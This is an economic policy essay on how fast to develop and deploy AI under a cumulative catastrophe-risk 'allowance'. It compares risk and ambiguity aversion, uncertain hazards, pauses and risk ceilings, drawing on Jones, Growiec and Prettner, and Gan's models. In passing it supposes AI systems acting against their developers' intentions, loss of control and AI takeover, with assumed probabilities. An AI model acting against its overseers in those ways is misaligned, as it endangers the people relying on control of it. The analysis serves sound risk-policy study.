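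The same reasoning applies to an AI programme that an outside event, such as a war, might end. Suppose the balance is known to be 5 points, r is 0.5, and there is an even chance that the programme stops after the first of two periods. The planner should spend 4 points in the first period instead of 2.5, because the second may never come. If the planner also dislikes short programmes, and judges each possible history by the logarithm of its total benefit, first-period spending rises to 4.27.

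The effect reverses when spending itself shortens the programme. For the exponentially distributed balance with an average of 5 points, the best constant rate falls from 0.25 to 0.14 points a year if the planner judges each history by the logarithm of its total discounted benefit, because slower spending makes a short programme less likely. Bommier's argument supports faster spending only to the extent that the planner cannot control when the programme ends.

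### How risk aversion shrinks the allowance

All of these rates take the allowance as given. Risk aversion has a larger effect on how big an allowance a society should accept, because it determines the value of higher incomes relative to staying alive.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for good. The planner chooses the number of years of use. Another year is worth having as long as

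value of a year of life < growth rate/hazard,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since policymakers' figures imply some $250,000 for a year of life and consumption per person is about $40,000. The right-hand side is 10. So the planner should use the AI until people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

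How long that takes depends on r, which here applies to consumption. With r = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years of use and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With r = 2, consumption needs to rise only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With r = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk. The corresponding allowances are 40, 4.5 and 2.4 points. If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6, so the allowance is zero in all three cases.

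Values of 2 or 3 are consistent with the r = 0.5 of the worked examples, because r in the examples is over points of risk and Jones's is over consumption. If each point buys a lasting 10% rise in consumption, as in his first case, a planner with r = 2 over consumption has a relative risk aversion over total points of about 0.5 after 5 points and about 1 after 10.

Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble taken when AI is adopted. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 35% when r is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% at r = 2, because utility then has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly near it.

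Longer lives change the limits much more than wealth does. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limits rise to 29% at r = 2 and 26.5% at r = 3. Fewer deaths from disease directly offset deaths from a catastrophe, and this benefit isn't constrained by the ceiling on the value of consumption. A large allowance therefore depends mainly on a medical forecast. It also depends on Jones's assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is equal to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many would judge extinction worse, which would lower the limits, and that waiting until the risk has fallen may be better than taking it immediately.

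Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far smaller figures. They compare continued growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that brings either 30% annual growth or immediate extinction. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 45% at r = 1, 0.28% at r = 1.5 and about 0.001% at r = 2. If the danger instead grows with consumption and nobody reduces it, they find that a planner with r = 1.5 should never accept the takeover.

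Most of the gap between 4.9% and 0.001% at r = 2 comes from the different values of life in the two models. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, whatever r is. Growiec and Prettner give death the same utility as life at a subsistence minimum, and their results require present consumption to be about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at r = 1, which is plausible, but 430 years at r = 1.5 and 47,000 at r = 2. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. The finding that a planner with r = 2 accepts almost no risk therefore reflects the scale of the utility function more than aversion to risk. Jones's few percent is the better guide.

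Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their utility function cannot separate risk aversion from substitution over time. They also note that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are much less averse to this kind of risk than most people. In Jones's first model, raising r from 1 to 2 cuts the allowance from 40 points to 4.5, so the allowance could vary ninefold depending on who decides.

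Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers a check that does not depend on r as long as the risk is small. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. By that standard, spending one percentage point of the allowance is worthwhile only if it benefits each person by at least about $100,000.

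### When expected learning calls for waiting

Planners may also spend less now because they expect to know more later. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that this is right only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the usual utility function, risk aversion is r and prudence is r + 1, so r must be below 1.

A small example shows the same dividing line. A planner has a known balance of 5 points to spend over two periods, and can spend the second period's points on either of two families of AI systems. One family will bring 2 units of benefit per point and the other half a unit, but nobody yet knows which is which. A planner who expects never to find out will split the later points evenly and get 1.25 units per point, while one who expects to find out before spending them will put them all into the better family and get 2.

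With r = 0.5, the prospect of learning lowers first-period spending from 2.2 points to 1.7, because saved points become more productive. With r = 2, it raises spending from 2.6 to 2.9, because the planner now needs fewer points for a comfortable second period and spends the rest immediately. With r = 1, it has no effect. Expected progress in safety research is therefore a reason to spend less now only for planners willing to accept a lean period in return for a better one later, and only if the knowledge comes with time, without running the dangerous systems.

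## Uncertainty about the hazard rather than the balance

In the savings examples, the planner knew how many points a unit of AI activity would use up but was unsure of the balance. The hazard of present systems is at least as uncertain as the risk already taken. There is a serious argument that uncertainty about the hazard should not slow anyone down.

### Why only the average seems to count

Suppose a government must decide once whether to deploy a system. On some scale of value, the future is worth 100 without the system, 101.5 with it and 0 after a catastrophe. Assessors think the chance of catastrophe is either 0 or 2%, with equal probability. If the chance is 0, deployment is worth 101.5. If it is 2%, deployment is worth 0.98 × 101.5 = 99.47. The average is 100.485, the same as if everyone knew the chance was 1%.

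This holds for any planner who maximises expected utility, however risk-averse. Risk aversion affects the value the planner puts on each outcome, but expected utility weights each value by its probability. When a probability is uncertain, only its mean matters, so the government should deploy in both cases.

A planner could accept the argument and charge activity against the allowance at its average hazard. If the balance is 5 points and the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 points per unit of activity, the average is 0.5 and the balance covers ten units. The true chance of catastrophe from those ten units is then either 2.0% or 7.7%. These average 4.8%, slightly below the 4.9% chance from a hazard known to total 5 points.

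With a lognormal range of a factor of ten each way, though, the average hazard is about twice the best guess. Even a planner who uses the average and otherwise ignores the spread must therefore halve the activity that the best guess would allow.

### Surviving an unknown hazard

Over a long period, uncertainty about the hazard lowers the total risk. If the hazard is 1% a year for 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. If it is instead equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year, the chance is 0 in one case and 63.2% in the other, which averages 31.6%.

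The reason is that a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. With a 2% hazard, it has often already happened by the later years, and the danger in those years then does no further damage. Raising the hazard from 1% to 2% therefore adds 24 percentage points to the risk, while lowering it from 1% to 0 removes 39. The chance of survival e^(−hT) is a convex function of h, so its average over several hazards is higher than its value at the average hazard.

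Survival also lowers the average hazard, which starts at 1% a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the dangerous case is slightly less likely than the safe one, and the average is 0.90%. It is 0.54% after 50 years and 0.24% after 100. The average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the planner's beliefs about the hazard, so it drops faster when the planner is more uncertain.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this idea to impatience. In experiments, people discount delayed rewards as though the danger of losing them fell with time, and Sozou showed that uncertainty about the size of a constant hazard can produce this pattern. If beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1% a year, the chance of surviving T years is 1/(1 + 0.01T), so the risk over 50 years is 33.3%.

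The economist Martin Weitzman found something similar for discount rates. *The discount rate is not zero* explains that the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods, because the higher rates shrink the value of the future to almost nothing. Christian Gollier reached the opposite result in 2004 by measuring a project's value at its end instead of its start, which makes the effective rate rise towards the highest plausible one. A planner dealing with hazard need not choose between these results, because e^(−hT) is the probability of surviving to time T, and probabilities under competing hypotheses combine by averaging.

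The gain from uncertainty depends on the hazard staying the same for decades. Suppose that developers replace their systems every six months and that each new generation's hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year, regardless of the previous generation's. The risk over 50 years is then 39.3%, the same to one decimal place as for a hazard known to be 1% a year. Years without a catastrophe under one generation would provide no evidence about the next. For AI, the hazard is probably partly persistent, since shared testing flaws make errors persist from model to model.

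Persistent errors make a serious breach of the allowance more likely, even though they lower the total risk. After ten years, a sure hazard of 1% has used 10 points. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, there is an even chance that the ten years have used 20 points. If an allowance of 10 points limits the planner's own probability of catastrophe, the argument from averages succeeds. But if assessors will later measure the hazard and hold the programme to what they find, a planner who relied on the average may have to stop early or may already have exceeded the allowance.

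### An unknown cost instead of an unknown stock

Economists have studied a related question for mines, where either the amount of ore or the cost of extracting it may be unknown. Hoel (1978), in *Resource Extraction, Uncertainty, and Learning*, considered two deposits, one beneath the other. The owner knows everything about the upper deposit but learns the size of the lower one, and what each unit from it will cost, only after using up the upper one. The more the lower deposit is worth on average, the faster the owner works the upper one.

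Hoel found that if the average stays the same, greater uncertainty about size slows the owner down and greater uncertainty about cost speeds the owner up. Changing beliefs without changing the average value of the lower deposit does not affect the pace, so the two kinds of uncertainty affect it differently only because they change that average value differently.

Each additional unit of ore is worth less than the last, so a large deposit does not fully make up for the chance of a small one. Uncertainty about costs is different because the owner can adjust how much to extract. Suppose that the lower deposit is unlimited, that n units bring a benefit of 10n − n²/2, and that each unit costs b. The owner does best to extract 10 − b units, for a net gain of (10 − b)²/2. If b is 5, the gain is 12.5. If b is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the gain is 32 or 2, an average of 17. An owner who had to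 extract 5 units whatever the cost would gain only 12.5 on average, so the extra 4.5 comes entirely from extracting more when the cost is low and less when it is high.

The hazard of the next generation of AI systems looks like such a cost. If it is, uncertainty about it would be a reason to hurry, because society could do a great deal if the hazard turned out to be low and hold back if it turned out to be high. This reasoning applies to a society that has no cumulative limit and only weighs the expected harm of each unit against its benefit. It also assumes that society would in fact hold back. Three companies racing each other might run the next systems at full scale whatever the measured hazard, like the owner who always extracts 5 units.

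With an allowance, activity today and activity later draw on one balance, whereas in Hoel's mine, working the upper deposit faster does not deplete the lower one. Economists sometimes use a fixed, finite stock as a simple stand-in for a resource that becomes steadily more expensive and never quite runs out, but Hoel warned that the two have different implications under uncertainty. A hard limit on risk and a price on risk could likewise lead to opposite advice about an unknown hazard.

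Risk aversion can reverse the result even when the uncertainty is about a cost. *The Allocation of a Natural Resource When the Cost of a Substitute* (Hanson, 1977) models a society that divides its savings between capital and an exhaustible resource, and learns the cost of a substitute for the resource only in the next period. A risk-neutral society should use more of the resource at first and save more capital, so that it can benefit more from a cheap substitute. A society that judges a plan by its worst outcome should save more of the resource. Between these extremes, whether it should use more or save more of the resource depends on how risk-averse it is.

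The arrival date of a substitute may also be unknown. For AI, the substitute might be a kind of system that brings the same benefits with almost no hazard. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, found that in a large class of cases an uncertain arrival date speeds up early use of a small stock and slows early use of a large one. They also found that no single certain date has the same effect as the uncertain one.

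In the extreme case, the substitute makes any saved points worthless. Suppose the balance is 5 points, the discount rate is 5% and relative risk aversion r is 0.5. If the substitute will certainly arrive in ten years, spending should start at 0.79 points a year, as for any ten-year allowance. If it instead has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is still ten years, but the planner in effect discounts at 15% and should start at 1.5 points a year. Half of the time the substitute arrives within seven years, and any points still saved are wasted. This is a reason to spend faster only if such a substitute is actually coming.

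### A fixed balance and an unknown hazard

To see what an unknown hazard does under an allowance, return to two periods without discounting. The balance is 5 points, and a unit of activity uses either 0.2 or 0.8 points, with equal odds. The planner chooses first-period activity n, then learns the hazard h and uses up the rest of the balance in the second period. Later activity is

5/h − n,

which is 25 − n or 6.25 − n. If the hazard were known to be 0.5, the balance would cover ten units, five in each period.

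With logarithmic utility (r = 1), the best n makes the value of one more unit now equal to its average value later:

1/n = ½ × 1/(25 − n) + ½ × 1/(6.25 − n).

This reduces to 4n² − 93.75n + 312.5 = 0, so n is 4.02, and the planner cuts first-period activity by about a fifth from 5 units. When the balance is unknown instead, at 2 or 8 points, it has the same 60% spread around its average as this hazard, but the planner cuts activity by nearly half, to 2.6 units.

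The cut is smaller because uncertainty about the hazard raises the average amount of activity the balance can cover. The balance covers 25 units if the hazard is 0.2 and 6.25 if it is 0.8, for an average of 15.6 instead of 10. A planner certain of 15.6 units would use 7.8 in the first period. Precaution lowers that to 4.0, but most of that reduction offsets the higher average.

Below r = 1 the two effects can balance differently. An extra unit now always takes away one unit later, and the value of a later unit is proportional to (5/h − n)^(−r). Uncertainty slows the planner when this value is a convex function of h. Differentiating twice shows that it is convex as long as

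r + 2 × (share of the balance used in the first period) > 1.

A planner with r of 1 or more therefore always slows down. With r = 0.5, a small spread slows the planner only if the first period uses more than a quarter of the balance. If it uses less, the planner should speed up, because the chance of a very low hazard lowers the average value of a saved unit by more than the chance of a high one raises it.

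The table shows how uncertainty changes first-period activity in the two-period case and in a ten-period programme where the planner learns the truth after the first period. In all four rows, the average balance is 5 points and the average hazard is 0.5 points per unit.

| What is unknown | Periods | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, 0.2 or 0.8 per unit | 2 | −12% | −20% | −27% |
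| Hazard, 0.2 or 0.8 per unit | 10 | +7% | −4% | −17% |
| Balance, 2 or 8 points | 2 | −44% | −48% | −53% |
| Balance, 2 or 8 points | 10 | −31% | −38% | −47% |

The case for caution is thus much weaker for an unknown hazard than for an unknown balance, and it depends far more on r. In a long programme, committee members who disagree about risk aversion might not agree on whether to slow down for an unknown hazard. The example also assumes that the planner learns the true hazard after one period without giving anything up, and developers cannot yet measure it nearly that well.

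### Missing a target

The economist William Brainard gave a different reason for caution in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which considers a policymaker who does not know how strongly a policy will work. Central banks took up the idea because they do not know exactly how much a change in interest rates will move inflation. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) gives the central banker Alan Blinder's version of the advice, which is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less".

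Suppose the planner wants to use exactly the balance B over some period. The activity n will use hn points, and the cost of missing the target is (hn − B)². If the hazard has an average m and a standard deviation σ, the average cost is

(mn − B)² + σ²n².

The term σ²n² is the variance that the planner's own activity creates. Doubling the activity doubles its average effect but quadruples this variance, so the planner stops short of the target. The minimum is at

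n = (B/m) × 1/(1 + v²), where v = σ/m.

B/m would be the right amount of activity if the hazard were certain to equal its average. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, m is 0.5, σ is 0.3 and v is 0.6, so the planner should do 7.4 units in total instead of 10. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* derives the same formula for interest rates. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is best in a model where the policymaker acts repeatedly.

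When the range for the hazard extends tenfold above and below the best guess, v is about 1.7 and the formula cuts activity to a quarter of what the average hazard would allow. The average hazard is twice the best guess, so a planner whose best guess is 0.5 should do about 1.3 units of activity, when the best guess alone would allow 10.

If the planner is also uncertain about the balance, and errors in the balance are unrelated to errors in the hazard, this uncertainty does not affect n. Only the average balance matters, as for the planner with quadratic utility. Brainard's planner cuts activity when the hazard is uncertain but ignores uncertainty about the balance, while the planner with logarithmic utility cuts much more for an uncertain balance.

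Errors in the hazard and in the risk already taken are unlikely to be unrelated, because the estimates partly rest on the same tests. Let τ be the standard deviation of the risk already taken and ρ its correlation with the hazard, and let B now be the average balance. The best activity becomes

n = (mB − ρστ)/(m² + σ²).

If high past risk is correlated with high present hazard, ρ is positive and activity falls further. Suppose the balance is 2 or 8 points, so that τ is 3. When the small balance always comes with the high hazard, n falls from 7.4 to 4.7. The planner with logarithmic utility also reduces first-period activity, from 1.9 units if the errors are independent to 1.7 if they coincide.

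A negative correlation has the opposite effect. If the small balance always comes with the low hazard, the remaining activity is ten units in both cases (2/0.2 and 8/0.8), and the formula gives exactly ten. The Bank of England notes that Brainard himself knew of such exceptions to caution. One could arise for AI if assessors had a good estimate of a model's lifetime danger but did not know how much of it came at release, since more risk in the past would then mean less to come.

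A large error shared by both estimates can stop the programme. In the earlier example with an allowance of 8 points, best guesses of 3 points for the risk already taken and 0.5 points per company-month for the hazard allow ten company-months. If a single unknown factor multiplies both guesses and has a 95% range of three in each direction, the formula allows four company-months, compared with 5.6 if the errors were independent. If the range is about five in each direction, the formula allows none, while independent errors would still allow nearly three company-months. The defensible range for these quantities is a factor of ten.

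That last result comes largely from the quadratic cost, which makes a rare overdraft of 50 points count a hundred times as much as one of 5. The same cost punishes underspending, so leaving 2 points unused is as bad as overdrawing by 2. That makes sense for a central bank with an inflation target but hardly for an allowance, which is only a limit. Penalizing underspending can even reverse the advice, so that the formula recommends running a more dangerous system more. With a balance of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point per unit, it gives 2.0 units when the average hazard is 0.5 and 2.4 units when it is 0.8, because the effect of the more dangerous system is more predictable in proportion to its size. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) describes the same reversal in interest-rate policy, which occurs when v is above 1.

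Brainard's rule does not prevent overdrafts either. At 7.4 units and a hazard of 0.8, the planner uses 5.9 points against a balance of 5. A planner who weights the squared overdraft five times as heavily as the squared underspend would do 6.5 units, and one who accepts no overdraft would do 6.25. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that activity creates uncertainty about how much risk it will add, and that shared errors increase that uncertainty.

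### Disliking unknown odds

People often dislike unknown odds for their own sake, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two, whichever colour they bet on. This preference is inconsistent with the premise that only the average of an unknown hazard matters.

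*Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2022) describes the two most common ways to model ambiguity aversion. In the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff and colleagues introduced in 2005, the planner calculates a plan's expected value under each possible hazard and averages these values with extra weight on the bad ones. Relative ambiguity aversion sets the amount of extra weight, just as r does for ordinary risk. In the worst-case model, the planner considers only the hazard under which the plan does worst. The worst-case model is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

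An ambiguity-averse planner and a worst-case planner can choose differently in the single deployment decision. Deployment was worth 101.5 if the hazard was 0 and 99.47 if it was 2%, compared with 100 for not deploying. A planner with a relative ambiguity aversion of 20 gives the 2% case a weight of 60% instead of 50%, as though the chance of catastrophe were 1.2% instead of 1%, and still deploys. Such a planner would refuse only if its aversion were above about 110. A worst-case planner refuses because 99.47 is less than 100.

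The smooth model has little effect because the two possible values are close together. If the chance of catastrophe were either 0 or 20% and a successful deployment were worth 115, the values would be 115 and 92, and an aversion of about 6 would be enough to refuse the deployment. Ambiguity aversion therefore matters more for a decision that could use up tens of points at once than for an ordinary release.

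Climate economists have found small effects for thresholds too. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) show that ambiguity aversion changes the best policy in two ways, because a policy affects the chance of tipping and has different effects before and after the tipping point. In their numerical model, aversion to the unknown odds of tipping raised the best carbon tax only slightly.

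Jensen and Traeger reach a similar result for climate sensitivity, the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Raising relative ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 increased their estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide by less than $4. They say the effect is small partly because later policymakers learn how sensitive the climate is and adjust. Earlier studies that fixed the policy in advance found larger effects. In Jensen and Traeger's model, the extra charge reached almost 150% in states far from the best path, with very high carbon levels and great uncertainty.

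AI may be closer to such a state. If the allowance could already be overdrawn, and companies can't be relied on to slow down when the hazard turns out to be high, the reasons the effect was small for the climate don't apply. Jensen and Traeger doubt that present policymakers should be more cautious because later ones may ignore bad news. But if a regulator knows that companies will not respond, planning for that is ordinary foresight, and it would justify caution even without ambiguity aversion.

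Ambiguity aversion does not always lead to more caution. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* summarises a study in which aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damage raised the optimal level of emissions cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the costs of those cuts lowered it. The benefits society would give up by slowing AI are also poorly known. Chambers and Melkonyan (2016) show in *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy* that opposite recommendations can follow even when everyone agrees on time preference, attitudes to risk and the degree of ambiguity.

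Worst-case planning is also difficult when the range of hazards has no upper limit, because the planner must choose a cut-off. Suppose the balance is known to be 5 points, and the best guess of the hazard is 0.5 points per company-month, with a 95% range that reaches ten times that guess. The planner would assume 5 points per company-month and allow one company-month. With a 99% range, the worst hazard is about 10 points per company-month, and the allowed activity halves. The result depends largely on the cut-off, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. Jensen and Traeger make the same complaint about climate models, in which the worst conceivable outcomes are too bad to base a plan on.

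A more basic objection to both models is that they can make free information bad news. Suppose exactly one of two AI systems is safe, and nobody has any idea which. Licensing the safe one is worth 100, licensing the other 0, and licensing neither 30. A regulator who chooses by coin toss has a 50% chance of picking the safe system, however likely each is to be the safe one, so choosing this way has an expected value of 50. A worst-case regulator therefore plans to toss the coin and license the system it selects.

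Suppose the coin then selects system 1. The chance that system 1 is safe could be anything from 0 to 100%, so in the worst case licensing it is worth 0, and the regulator now prefers to license neither system. The same would have happened with system 2. The regulator has abandoned a good plan after learning nothing about safety, and it could have predicted this. Before the toss, it would have paid up to 20 for an official to toss the coin and issue the licence without telling anyone the result.

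A later version of the smooth model, which Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2009, removes the inconsistency. The planner works backwards from the last decision, as Jensen and Traeger do, so each choice takes later ones into account. A worst-case regulator who reasons this way knows that it will refuse the licence after seeing the coin, so it licenses neither system from the start. Its choices are now consistent, but it would still rather not see the result.

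That is a serious fault in a rule for spending a risk allowance, because managing the allowance depends on regulators wanting every test result and incident report they can get. A planner who maximises expected utility is never made worse off by free information. A regulator who wants to be more cautious can keep this guarantee by openly putting more weight on the high hazards, such as 60% instead of 50%, and updating those weights by Bayes' rule as results come in.

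## When waiting also uses up the allowance

An allowance for AI risk can shrink even while nobody trains anything new, because the systems already in use carry some danger every month. A regulator who waits for better test results can't assume that the allowance will stay the same size, as oil left in the ground would.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

State hazard grows over time because each extra month of use gives people another chance to misuse a system, and the system another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows beforehand, and it is the same whether the advance takes a month or a year.

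Suppose that existing systems use up 0.1 points of the allowance a month, that each new model uses 2 points once, and that new models leave the monthly figure unchanged. A developer who releases four models in two years uses 8 points for the releases and 2.4 for the 24 months, a total of 10.4. Releasing the same four models over four years uses 8 points for the releases and 4.8 for the 48 months, a total of 12.8. A developer who releases nothing still uses 1.2 points a year, so a balance of 5 points lasts a little over four years.

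To state this in general, let h(F) be the state hazard at capability F, k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and t′(F) the time spent per unit of capability. Before any progress in safety, Gan writes cumulative hazard as

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Speed enters only through t′(F). Slowing down therefore raises the first integral and leaves the second unchanged.

A small leak of this kind means the planner should spend slightly more slowly, while a large one means it should spend much faster. Take the known balance of 5 points, with a discount rate of 5% and r = 0.5, and suppose that existing systems use 0.1 points a year until the programme ends and someone switches them off. Spending on new activity still falls by 10% a year, but each further year of the programme now uses up the leak as well as that year's spending. With r = 0.5, another year is worthwhile only while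 that spending exceeds the leak. The planner therefore starts at 0.45 points a year instead of 0.50 and stops after 15 years. If the leak is 1.2 points a year, as in the example with four models, the planner starts at 1.46 and finishes within two years, because most of any allowance saved would leak away.

The advice to hurry holds only if nothing can reduce the leak before the programme ends. Safety research might, and the disagreement about delay is mostly about how much it could reduce the leak.

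### Slowing down without learning anything

Gan's 2026 papers on pacing AI use the same model and numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which has 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of losing control of AI. The 75% is an assumption, not a measurement. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and also mentions a forecasting group's 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100.

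Gan also assumes that the 139 points of cumulative hazard (ln 4) corresponding to the 75% are split evenly, with about 69 points of state hazard and 69 of step hazard.

Suppose that developers take twice as long over every level of capability and learn nothing about safety in the extra time. State hazard doubles to 139 points and step hazard stays at 69. The total is 208 points, or 3 × ln 2, and the probability of catastrophe is

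1 − e^(−3 ln 2) = 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%.

The probability would have stayed at 75% if all the danger came from advances, and risen to 94% if it all came from months of use. Going twice as fast would lower it from 75% to 65%, but no speed could bring it below 50%, because the advances alone carry a 50% chance of catastrophe. On these assumptions, going faster is safer. Delay is equally safe only if what people learn in the extra time lowers the hazard by a third on average.

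The 87.5% also assumes that the extra time is spread evenly across the capability range. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%), and the total doubles every six months. If a regulator cuts the capability research share to 7.7%, development takes 30 months instead of 18. The first levels of capability take two and a half times as long, but the last ones take only about a quarter longer, because the developer has much more computing power by then. Three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, which full-speed developers cross in the last three months. Most of the extra time is therefore added where the danger is low, and if safety research is useless, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 80%.

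### What a month of delay buys

Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that protects every later system. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of advance)] × e^(−S),

where S is the knowledge accumulated so far. Adding ln 2, or 0.69, to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Nobody knows how fast S grows, so Gan estimates the rate from a second judgment in the worked example, that regulation could lower the 75% to around 40%. He reads this as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace and computing power stops growing. To match the 40%, S must grow by 0.086 a month, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3% each month. After a year, the 139 points ahead shrink to 49. Waiting adds only about 2 points, because the first systems are not very dangerous. The total is 51 points, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

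A short delay lowers the total hazard when

m × A > w,

where m is the monthly growth of safety knowledge, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the state hazard of a month's waiting. At the start of Gan's scenario the left side is 11.9 points and the right side 0.2, so the first month of delay saves 11.7 points. The saving shrinks as the systems in use become more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From about month 16 of the 18, delay adds more danger than it removes. In the example with four models, 10.4 points lie ahead and a month's wait costs 0.1, so delay pays if a month of safety research removes more than about 1% of later hazard.

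When m is uncertain, only its average matters for a short delay, because the saving is proportional to m. For a long delay, the spread matters too. Suppose that a year of safety research is equally likely to achieve nothing or twice the fitted amount, with full-speed risk at 75% in both cases. A year's pause leaves a 76% chance of catastrophe in the first case and 17% in the second. The average is 46%, compared with 40% if the research were certain to achieve the fitted amount. Each further unit of knowledge removes less hazard than the one before, so doubling the research's effect lowers the risk by less than losing the effect raises it. Uncertainty about safety productivity therefore raises the total risk over a long period, whereas uncertainty about a constant hazard lowered it.

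The best time to pause depends on whether safety research improves as models do. Gan finds that a 12-month pause should start at once if safety research stays equally productive and early knowledge keeps its value. That pause leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if the research computing power is moved into safety work. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of early knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best start moves to month 9. Waiting until then has only a modest advantage, leaving a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

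### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard to 4.9 points a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 each. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The regulator must commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

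Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 282 points a month, 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, safety research must halve it 5.8 times. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the usual safety share by 20, but learning is only 2.7 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the fitted figure, even 30 months of it is not enough, and no rule can meet both promises.

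Gan then constructs a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted figure. The developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the developer can then repeat the full-speed path exactly, one year late, using one eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half and putting the rest into safety. Gan leaves open whether any rule works between 57% and 69%.

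This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the 69% bound and a 2% chance at the fitted productivity. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years' services. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces this loss to 4.1%, again with a risk of about 8%. That risk would exceed what remains of the allowance used earlier by about 3 points, because 3 of its 8 points are already taken.

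The ceiling alone guarantees far less, since thirty months at 4.9 points a month would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly but would run into the same shortage of time.

The two productivity bounds stay the same when Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion. They depend much more on whether early knowledge lasts. If half of it becomes useless as capability rises, this policy needs productivity slightly above the fitted value.

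### When safety research is weaker than expected

The table shows the chance of catastrophe under six rules from the same paper. Full speed carries a 75% risk in every column.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety, slowing research | 16.4% | 59.7% | 80.4% |
| 12-month pause, research computing power moved to safety | 20.2% | 54.2% | 70.1% |
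| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 45.9% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Monthly hazard ceiling | 64.5% | 99.5% | impossible to meet |
| Only older models for AI research | 68.2% | 87.1% | 91.9% |

In the first two columns, Gan sets each rule that slows development to delay some level of capability by a full year. The last column uses the same settings as the first.

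A ceiling on monthly hazard can make catastrophe more likely when safety research is weak, because developers then stay under the ceiling mainly by slowing down and spend many more months operating dangerous systems. If the regulator keeps the original ceiling, the delay grows to 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. This increase in risk depends on the table's assumption that weak safety research leaves the full-speed risk at 75%. If weak research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94% to 88% at half the fitted productivity, though development overruns the deadline by almost two years.

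Both pauses help even when safety research achieves nothing, which seems to contradict the 87.5% example. They help because computing power keeps growing during a pause. After a 12-month pause at the start, the developer passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Waiting adds 2.8 points of risk, and the faster passage avoids 20. A pause that starts after month 13 adds more risk than it avoids.

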